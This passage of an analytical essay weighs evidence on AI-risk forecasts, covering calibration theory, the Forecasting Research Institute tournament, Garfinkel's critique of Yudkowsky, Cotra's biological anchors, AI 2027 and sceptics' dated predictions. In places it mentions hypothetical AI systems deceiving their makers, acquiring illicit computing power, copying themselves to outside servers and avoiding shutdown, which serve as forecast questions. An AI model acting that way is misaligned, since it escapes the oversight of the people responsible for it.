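A less obvious problem is that researchers nearly always know how many of Calvin's answers were right on the whole test, which Calvin didn't know when he gave them. If the total is surprisingly low, the test was probably harder for him than anyone could have expected, so fewer than 80% of the answers he was 80% confident in would be right even if he had judged his evidence perfectly. In Dorst's example, you start with a 37.5% credence that Calvin is substantially overconfident. Learning that 70% of his 50 answers were right should raise your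 credence to 78%. But if you had already learned that the test was tricky enough to lower the success rate you should expect by ten percentage points, the same 70% should lower your credence to 22%.

Dorst therefore recommends working out how badly calibrated a reasonable person would be on a particular test, and comparing people's calibration with that. On his own test, people did worse than a perfectly reasonable person would have, but they were closer to that standard than to perfect calibration. A model that added large random errors to people's judgements came close to the results, as did one in which some people had more misleading evidence than others. Dorst warns, however, that he saw how well the second model suited the test only after he had the data.

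He applies the same reasoning to ranges, which is relevant to timelines. Someone who gives a 90% range is usually 95% sure of each end. In his simulations of hard tests, no more than 75% of the opinions held with 95% confidence were true. If the two ends were independent, at least 44% of the ranges would miss the truth, and the share would be higher because a range can't miss at both ends at once. So when the 90% ranges people give on hard subjects miss half the time, that isn't clear proof of bad reasoning.

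Dorst himself raises the objection that two reasonable people might apply different standards to the same evidence. If so, the reasonableness of 80% by Calvin's standards doesn't mean that you should be 80% sure, and step 2 fails even in the simplest case. People who disagree about AI risk often seem to have different standards, for instance about how much weight to give a long theoretical argument.

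A second objection is that Dorst makes it too easy to excuse a bad record, since anyone can blame misleading evidence. But this excuse should become less convincing as a forecaster gets feedback. The people in his study took the test once and had no chance to learn from it. Someone who has watched their 80% claims about AI come true 60% of the time for five years has had that chance, and a reasonable person would start saying 60%. And if other forecasters had the same information at the time and were well calibrated, the evidence can't have been very misleading.

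Dorst accepts that a calibration record is a great guide to how wrong someone's judgements were. A minister considering whether to rely on a forecaster's next 80% prediction can discount it because of the record, without deciding whether the forecaster was ever unreasonable. An accuser who says "you reason badly" also has to take the rest of Dorst's argument into account.

### Whether a one-off catastrophe has a correct probability

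Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody will ever have 33 settled forecasts of it. Some critics conclude that it has no correct probability, so no estimate can be too high or too low.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but argue that nobody has a good basis for estimating the existential risk from AI. Without a reference class, a forecaster could still rely on a theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a devastating asteroid impact, for example, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. There is no such theory of how people might lose control of an AI, so forecasters have to use their own judgement. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert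 put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions can't show whose estimate of a rare disaster to trust. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing this in their log scores.

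That number is so large partly because they assume that F and G answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters, and 1% is right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. So it is possible in principle to catch people who exaggerate rare risks. This is difficult for AI because nobody has 300 unrelated events that resemble losing control of a superintelligence.

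One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that its argument about uncertainty also applies to their own claims. They think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this.

Another proposal is to stop asking for a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, describes a die with one side that has a star, two that are blank and three that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on the unseen sides, though the visible sides alone would suggest 1/3. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the 4/6 Plausibility, meaning what is left after subtracting the evidence against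 it, and uses the gap between them to measure ignorance.

Lohn uses this to take apart a disagreement between two groups whose estimates of an AI catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%. Their Belief in a catastrophe could be identical:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

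The implied probability is the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against. Lohn made up these figures to fit the two estimates, and nobody has asked the groups for their own. But if the figures were right, the sceptics and the worried would disagree only about how good the reasons for feeling safe are, and accusing either group of too much confidence in the case for doom would not address their disagreement. Asking people separately about the evidence for and the evidence against would be an easy way to check.

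Belief and Plausibility are less useful for settling a charge. Lohn concedes that different rules for combining experts' answers can give strange and varied results. If two experts are 15% and 20% sure of a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 32% if they are otherwise ignorant, and about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule, if they think the rest of the evidence points to safety. A pair of numbers is also harder to prove wrong. No single roll of the die counts much against "somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6", and anyone betting on the roll still needs to choose odds. Even the 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. If each hidden side is instead equally likely to have a star or not, the answer is 5/12.

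A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, makes the most radical objection. It calls a probability canonical if every reasonable way of looking at the evidence leads to roughly the same number. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical, even for sizes nobody has seen hit the Earth, because everyone agrees on how asteroids move and new observations soon outweigh what people believed beforehand. The essay argues that p(doom) isn't canonical, because the evidence can't settle the number and people can't define the event precisely.

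In the author's view, the evidence so far fits both sides equally well. Optimists and pessimists both predicted no catastrophe at this stage, so a year without one should not change anyone's odds. The same news can also push people in opposite directions, so more of it could drive them further apart. If a new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is outrunning our ability to control it, and another that governments have had a useful warning and will now act.

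The essay makes this precise by comparing each worldview to a programming language. Each extra bit needed to write a theory as a program halves its starting probability. If a story about AI deceiving its makers takes ten more bits to write in one person's language than in another's, the first person gives it about a thousandth of the starting probability that the second does. The essay accepts that these probabilities can't be arbitrary, because the length of the program needed to translate between two languages limits how much their users' starting probabilities can differ.

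Doom is also hard to define. A common definition is the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", but nobody could confirm that a loss is permanent, however long they watched, because people might still recover. Two people who turn the phrase into an exact test will probably count different futures as doom, and so estimate the probability of different events. A definition with a time limit, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, avoids this problem. The Institute's definition requires AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

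Bayesians answer that a probability for a one-off event is a credence, not a measurement of a physical property like a coin's bias. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* lists the destruction of humanity by AI alongside two other events that can't repeat, Joe Biden winning the 2024 election and people landing on Mars before 2050. A 30% forecast for Biden would still have given a listener more information than "he might win". People who refuse to give a number for AI risk still have to decide whether to support a pause in AI development, and their choice will make sense for some probabilities of catastrophe and not for others.

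A Bayesian can also dispute that the evidence is neutral. The essay's argument depends on both worldviews having predicted everything up to now equally well. That is nearly true of the bare fact that we are still here, but much less plausible for details such as whether training gives AI systems the goals their makers intended, whether monitors catch the systems that misbehave, and how companies respond to accidents. People who disagree about p(doom) usually disagree about some of these too, so some observations are more likely on one view than on the other. But the essay is right that people argue about how an AI catastrophe would happen, whereas nobody argues about gravity, so agreement will come much more slowly than it does for asteroids.

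Even if several different numbers for p(doom) are reasonable, others can still be mistakes. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% by 2030 and 5% by 2040 has contradicted themselves. Someone who says that a certain discovery would double their estimate, and then doesn't change it when the discovery is made, has broken their own rule. An accuser can show mistakes like these without knowing the correct probability.

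### Making the charge checkable

The same essay recommends that the two sides look for precursors, meaning observable events that both expect to come before a catastrophe. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million worth of illicit computing power on its own. The two sides also need to agree beforehand on how the event should change their views, or they will interpret it in opposite ways once it happens.

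Suppose that a worried person gives this a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and a sceptic gives it 2%. Each also says what they would think afterwards (all the figures are invented):

| | p(doom) now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 50% | 70% | 41% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 0.6% |

The last column follows from the others, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each is. If the event happens, it favours the worried person's forecast by 15 to 1, and the ratio between the two people's odds of doom falls from about 99 to about 9. If it doesn't happen, the sceptic's forecast is favoured by only 1.4 to 1, and the ratio rises slightly.

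So a checkable charge needs a claim with a date, a rival number, and an observation that is more likely on one number than on the other. The accuser can work out in advance how much the result will count:

| Claim under attack | Accuser's number | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90% that AI will do this job unaided by the end of 2027" | 50% | Favours the claim by 1.8 to 1 | Favours the accuser by 5 to 1 |
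| "1% that an AI will copy itself to outside servers by the end of 2028" | 25% | Favours the accuser by 25 to 1 | Favours the claim by 1.3 to 1 |
| "90% that AI will pass this test between 2028 and 2030" | 40% | Favours the claim by 2.25 to 1 | Favours the accuser by 6 to 1 |

Each of these people risks more than their accuser does. In the second row, the sceptic could be right for years and gain very little credit, because the accuser also thought the event was unlikely. Two people who want an answer soon should look for an event to which one gives about 80% and the other about 20%, because either result would then favour one of them by 4 to 1.

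## Reading the forecasting record of each side

People who worry about AI risk and people who are sceptical of it have both been making dated forecasts about AI for years, and some of those dates have passed. Most of these forecasts are about how fast AI improves, so they test someone's timeline much more directly than their p(doom).

### A tournament of experts and superforecasters

The largest comparison of the two sides is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute counted 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reverses these two numbers, but her table has answers about AI from 88 superforecasters.) Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

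Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the format in an interview for Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first gave forecasts privately. They then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, joined mixed teams, and looked at other teams' forecasts. At each stage they could revise their numbers. They had to explain their forecasts, and teammates voted to award cash prizes for the most useful explanations. Nobody could check the forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about those dates.

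The median forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 moved like this:

| | First private forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' odds | 12.7 | 8.1 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds. Both groups lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters moved further from the experts' original estimates. Karger said persuasion was "largely a wash", and that the experts may have become less worried because of the news at the time.

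*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because it would be decades before anyone could embarrass them with the right answer. It also reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

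The lack of agreement may also have had practical causes. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants complained that they had to debate in written comments, that replies could take more than a week, and that everything took longer than expected. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. People who stop reading each other's arguments can't learn much from them, so the lack of agreement is poor evidence that either group was stubborn.

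The participants weren't typical of their professions either. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger thought the sample might also be skewed the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who joined may have been more worried than most superforecasters.

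### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the forecasters' scores. The institute singled out four questions about AI progress. Three were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

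| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | How far it favours the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 to 1 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' numbers by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on whether language models kept improving quickly, so their combined weight is closer to that of one result than of four, and one typical result favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

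The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected too much from climate technology and too little from AI, so a general habit of expecting technology to move fast would have helped them only on AI.

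Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking each group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't beat trend extension.

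Superforecasters and AI experts were about equally accurate overall on these questions, and neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the trend. That weakens an argument both sides use. A sceptic might say everyone should move towards the superforecasters' 0.38% because superforecasters are proven predictors, while someone worried about AI risk might say everyone should move towards the AI experts' 3% because the experts know the subject.

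The institute also looked for a direct link between accuracy and views on extinction. It ranked participants by their accuracy on the settled questions, divided them into four equal groups, and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

Karger had expected this a year earlier. He compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. If two people make the same forecast, the outcome can't show which of them is the better forecaster. He called it "completely wishful thinking" to suppose that two years would show who was right.

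The tournament also scored how well people predicted what others would say, and those who did best tended to give lower risks. Someone could cite this to accuse people worried about AI of overconfidence. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, against 3% for all the AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters did better on this measure mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts a lot.

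The extinction figures may also depend heavily on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. After the researchers showed them a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million. Karger's team hadn't tried this with the experts or the superforecasters. Both groups think about probabilities more often than most people do, so the effect on them would probably be smaller. Even so, part of the 3% or 0.38% that a critic calls overconfident may come from the form of the question.

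### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

The best-known attempt to use one person's record against them is Garfinkel (2022), *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote it after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He said that Yudkowsky's arguments deserved attention, but he objected that people who couldn't judge them were adopting the conclusion because Yudkowsky held it. He thought Yudkowsky's record didn't justify that deference.

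He gave two examples that he considered fairly clear:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive no later than 2010, and expected it to lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001, he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI that exceeded humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

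Garfinkel called three more examples disputable. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to find a few deep insights and build an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon transform the world. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the risk of doom at around 50%, although Garfinkel thought the arguments still had large gaps and relied too much on a very sudden jump in ability. In 2016, Yudkowsky gave prominence to "coherence arguments", which start from theorems about rational choice and conclude that advanced AI will behave as if it were maximising some goal. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, among others, has argued that the theorems imply little about how real AI systems will behave.

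Finally, Garfinkel complained that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003, but mainly because he had been slow to see the danger of AI.

Garfinkel titled his list "some cherry-picked examples" and said that a balanced list would make Yudkowsky look better. He usually disapproves of cherry-picking, but thought it was fair here because Yudkowsky is already widely respected and often mentions his own successes. Garfinkel also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the essay.

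With that admission, the list supports a modest conclusion. Garfinkel claimed only that Yudkowsky's record was "at best fairly mixed" and that he has some tendency towards dramatic views held too confidently. Chosen failures can show that a record isn't spotless, so the first claim is secure. The second is harder to establish from two settled forecasts, because Yudkowsky made both when he was very young, within about two years of each other, and both depended on a belief that technology was about to speed up. We also can't tell from them how often the claims he is 90% sure of come true.

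Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast counts against his short AI timelines more than against his view of what a superintelligence would do. The technology never came, so the forecast was wrong about the date, but nobody found out whether it would have killed everyone. The example looks the most relevant to extinction because it combined an emerging technology, an early date and a high chance of doom, and Garfinkel chose it partly for that reason.

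The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the strongest reply in the comments. He thought Yudkowsky did tend to be overconfident, but objected that Garfinkel's method rewards people who keep quiet or repeat the average view, since they have no record of bold claims to criticise. Ngo wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He also thought it significant that so many people concerned with AI had moved towards Yudkowsky's ideas over the previous decade.

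Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from having accurate credences. He is right, and the accusation of overconfidence is about credences. Ngo's point that Yudkowsky saw the possibility of AI catastrophe early is a reason to take that possibility seriously, as Garfinkel agrees people should, but it isn't a reason to prefer a credence of 99% to one of 10%.

Anyone who uses the 2008 debate against Yudkowsky should also look at Hanson's record in it. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data has held up better, but notes that Hanson praised Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. He also says Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points.

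### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, agreed in advance on one test of Yudkowsky's forecasting, so it was not cherry-picked. In early 2022, each gave a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, as Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

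An AI reached gold level in the last year the forecasts covered. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by 2 to 1. It also favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about 7 to 1 over the 2.3% that the superforecasters gave later in 2022. If no AI had reached gold level, the result would have favoured Christiano over Yudkowsky by only 1.1 to 1 (92% divided by 84%). Yudkowsky did better, though he too expected it not to happen.

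Christiano had written that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to "just not update much" either way. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. The systems that reached gold level in 2025 solved five of the six problems and missed the last, so his forecast scored slightly better than a higher one would have.

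Even a surprising gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad might reveal little about AI in general. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that a specialised mathematics system could win gold if that year's problems happened to be solvable by brute force. A medal for a general language model would be more informative, and the systems that won gold were language models.

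Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds. That is a substantial change to a timeline, but it doesn't by itself imply a higher p(doom), because someone can expect AI ten years sooner and still think people will control it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The most influential timeline of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the forecast that Yudkowsky attacked in the dialogue with Humbali. Scott Alexander went back to it in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

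Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to guess how much computing it would take to train AGI. These included the computing done by a human brain and the computing done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected how much computing power AI developers would be able to use, counting better algorithms as extra computing power because they achieve the same result with fewer calculations. Her median date for when developers could afford enough computing power to train AGI was 2053.

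Alexander thinks she got the hardest part right, because AI has improved mainly through bigger data centres, at a rate that people can measure. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used newer data to check a later version of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Total effective computing power | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

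Most of the error comes from the first row. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power of the best AI in 2020. If effective computing power grew 3.6 times a year, developers would reach that level in about 2042, but if it grew 10.7 times a year, they would reach it in about 2032. Cotra's median was later because her model was more complicated. When Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

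Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI, partly because researchers can't optimise directly for a goal nobody has reached. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to gain, than on easy ones like the one in the study. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

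Two critics saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly argued that Cotra's answer depended on computer chips continuing to get cheaper, but added that readers should distrust her figure for algorithms. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also called the model overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

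Hobbhahn's criticism is a good example of a charge of overprecision because he named the mistake and said where in the model it was, so anyone could fix it. In the simplified calculation above, if computing power grows at the rate Cotra expected and algorithms improve by a factor of 1.3, 2 or 3 a year, the date is about 2042, 2036 or 2033 respectively. Someone who had used the whole range would have given much more weight to the early 2030s, while Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones Alexander now considers typical.

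Alexander's verdict annoyed some people on Yudkowsky's side. Yudkowsky had called Cotra's method useless, partly because somebody would probably discover a new approach to AI that made the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replied that this hadn't happened, so Cotra had mostly been right to expect smooth, measurable progress. But he gave Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because present methods would work quickly or because people would find better ones.

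One critic answered that this was too kind to Cotra, because she had been wrong about the date and Yudkowsky had been right. The critic argued that a new approach had arrived in 2024, when developers learned to improve answers by letting a model compute for longer before replying. Alexander had mentioned this too, but thought it too small to explain the error. The critic also said that an estimate based partly on the nervous systems of ancient worms should have made everyone suspicious of the rest. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, and that using only the most plausible one hardly changed the result. The critic still thought the method was unsound, even if its absurd guesses happened to cancel.

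A friend of Cotra's objected that people were treating her median as if it were her whole forecast. Cotra gave AGI about a 15% chance before 2036, and perhaps 10% for the years from 2025 to 2036. Believers in short timelines might have given those years 40%. If AGI arrives in that period, the evidence will favour their view over hers by about 4 to 1, which is useful but not enough to discredit her forecast. Yudkowsky never published a probability for each date, so nobody can score his forecasts in the same way.

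Both sides are also judging forecasts before the outcomes are known. We already know that Cotra's growth rates were wrong, but we won't know whether her date for AGI was wrong until AGI arrives. Alexander says that a median in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but in spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050, assuming that AGI comes this century. Part of the difference comes from the panel's demanding definition of AGI. Alexander may well be right, but his evidence against Cotra's date is newer forecasts, which could also be overconfident.

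This record is little evidence about whether Cotra or Yudkowsky is closer on extinction, because Cotra's model didn't estimate danger. But since the model failed, people who used its 2050s forecast to justify a low estimate of risk before 2040 have reason to raise that estimate. People reassured by a detailed model also have reason to ask which of its numbers the author checked least.

### AI 2027

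*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario of AI development. In the scenario, AI that can program better than any human arrives in March 2027, superintelligence follows within about a year, and in one of two endings AI wipes out humanity in 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented 2027 as the most likely year for these breakthroughs, but their median dates were later.

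In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecasting models behind the dates. One model extended a trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In one version of the model, each doubling of this length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total.

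Titotal objected that such a curve brings AI to any level of ability within a few years, almost regardless of where AI is now. The arithmetic supports this. An AI that can do one-hour tasks today would reach tasks that take a working month (167 hours) in about 22 months, and one that can only do one-minute tasks would get there in about 30. If every doubling took the same four months, they would need about 30 and 53 months, a gap of about 23 months instead of 8. Titotal also thought there was little evidence for the accelerating curve, and found that a step described in the forecast's text had no effect in its code.

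Lifland agreed that several of the criticisms were correct, and the authors changed the model. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite score on this measure, so the doublings have to speed up at some point if AI is ever to get there. He also argued that people who ignore short timelines are relying on a forecast too. Those are fair points, but neither shows that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right amount. In December 2025, the authors released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one did.

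In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found most of the descriptive predictions on track, but estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace on the things they could measure. For example, they had expected coding agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the middle of 2025, but the best systems that summer scored about 75%. At 65% of the pace, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028.

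*AI 2027* made a smaller error than Cotra, in the opposite direction. Cotra expected effective computing power to grow each year by a multiple about a third as large as the actual one, while *AI 2027* predicted progress about one and a half times as fast as it turned out to be. These measures differ, so the comparison is a poor basis for ranking the forecasters. But a reader who took titotal's critique as proof that AI would develop slowly would also have been misled, because showing that a model can't support an early date doesn't show that the date is wrong.

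The scenario's record on 2025 gives very little evidence about its ending, which is still in the future. Its measured predictions concern test scores, money and computing power. Whether an AI would deceive its makers and then kill them depends on things that those predictions leave out.

### Dated predictions by sceptics

Sceptics of AI have a record too, though fewer people have collected it. These are some of the better-known predictions:

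| Who | When | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | January 2018 | No driverless taxis between arbitrary points in a major US city, even within a limited area, before 2032 | Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |
| Yann LeCun | January 2022 | Language models trained only on text won't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Models were answering such questions correctly by 2023 |
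| Bryan Caplan, economist | January 2023 | A bet that no AI would reliably get A grades on his exams by early 2029 | GPT-4 got an A within about three months, and Caplan said he expected to lose |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | January 2025 | No AGI in 2025, and little or no profit from AI models | Both correct |

This list is as hand-picked as Garfinkel's and deserves the same caution. The first three sceptics all underestimated how soon a machine would do a particular thing. Brooks deserves credit for publishing a long list of dated predictions in 2018 and reviewing it every January, including the items that went against him. He has also stressed that remote staff still help driverless cars when they get stuck, which is a reasonable point about what the taxis can do but a weaker argument against the claim that the service exists.

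Marcus's correct predictions deserve less credit than they seem to, because very few people expected AGI in 2025. If a sceptic gave a 99% chance that it wouldn't arrive that year and a worried person gave 90%, the result favours the sceptic by 1.1 to 1. Caplan's failed prediction is stronger evidence, because he accepted a bet just after ChatGPT got a D on his exam and found out he was wrong in three months instead of six years.

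The superforecasters in the tournament are a better-documented group of sceptics, and some of their boldest forecasts are still open. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. In a later study with 22 participants, the sceptical group gave about a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator would find that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Specific forecasts like these make sceptics much easier to hold to account than if they only said that fears of AI are overblown.

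How much a failed prediction should change a sceptic's p(doom) depends on why their estimate was low. LeCun's mistake removes a reason for a low estimate for someone who thought AI was safe because it would never understand the physical world, but not for someone who thought companies would keep control of AI however clever it became.

### From speed to danger

The tournament's organisers did ask participants how faster progress would change their estimates of extinction. After it ended, they asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction from AI:

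| | Original estimate | If AGI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The two questions defined extinction a little differently, and only some participants answered the second. Still, the figures give a rough limit on how much the forecasting record should change someone's forecast. A superforecaster who looks at the missed Olympiad medal forecast and concludes that AGI is almost certain by 2070 should, by their own estimates, raise their estimate of extinction risk to about 1%, four times their earlier figure but well below the experts' estimate. The experts' odds of extinction were initially about nine times the superforecasters', and they are still about six times as high when both groups assume early AGI.

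In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 participants, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically important work by 2100, with probabilities of 88% and 90% respectively. The organisers looked for the question, answerable by 2030, that would most narrow the gap between the groups' estimates of catastrophe. They calculated that the best one would narrow it by about one percentage point on average.

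The groups were much closer when they forecast a wider set of disasters, including a fall in population of at least half, over the next thousand years. The worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a lot of the groups' disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous.

The most useful forecasts to score would be about how quickly companies hand decisions to AI once it is capable, whether governments restrict it, and how much it changes the economy. The tournament included one such question, on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. AI experts gave this a 25% chance, and superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%. If it happened in the 2030s, it would favour the experts by about 10 to 1, on a question much closer to the two groups' real disagreement than any benchmark.

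## Handling claims that may never be checked

By 2100, people will know whether the world economy ever grew by more than 15% in a year, but they may never find out whether a superintelligence would have killed everyone. Forecasts of that outcome can't be checked if nobody builds a superintelligence, or if it is built and nobody survives.

### Who could show each claim wrong

| Claim | What would count against it | Who could say so, and when |
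|---|---|---|
| High risk: a superintelligence would probably kill everyone | Someone builds one and people survive | Anyone, but only some time after someone builds it |
| Low risk: a superintelligence probably wouldn't kill everyone | It kills everyone | Nobody, unless some people survive |
| Early arrival: AGI by 2030 | No AGI by the end of 2030 | Anyone, in January 2031 |
| Late arrival: no AGI before 2060 | AGI arrives before 2060 | Anyone, on the day it arrives |

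If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to point out that the sceptics were wrong. A pessimist could look foolish for decades, and someone who predicts an early date could look foolish quite soon.

Suppose you start at even odds between two claims. One gives a 90% chance of doom if someone builds a superintelligence, and the other gives 5%.

| What happens | Its chance on the 90% claim | Its chance on the 5% claim | Your credence in the 90% claim afterwards |
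|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a superintelligence | The same on both | The same on both | 50% |
| Someone builds one and people survive | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Someone builds one and it kills everyone | 90% | 5% | 94.7%, if you were still there |

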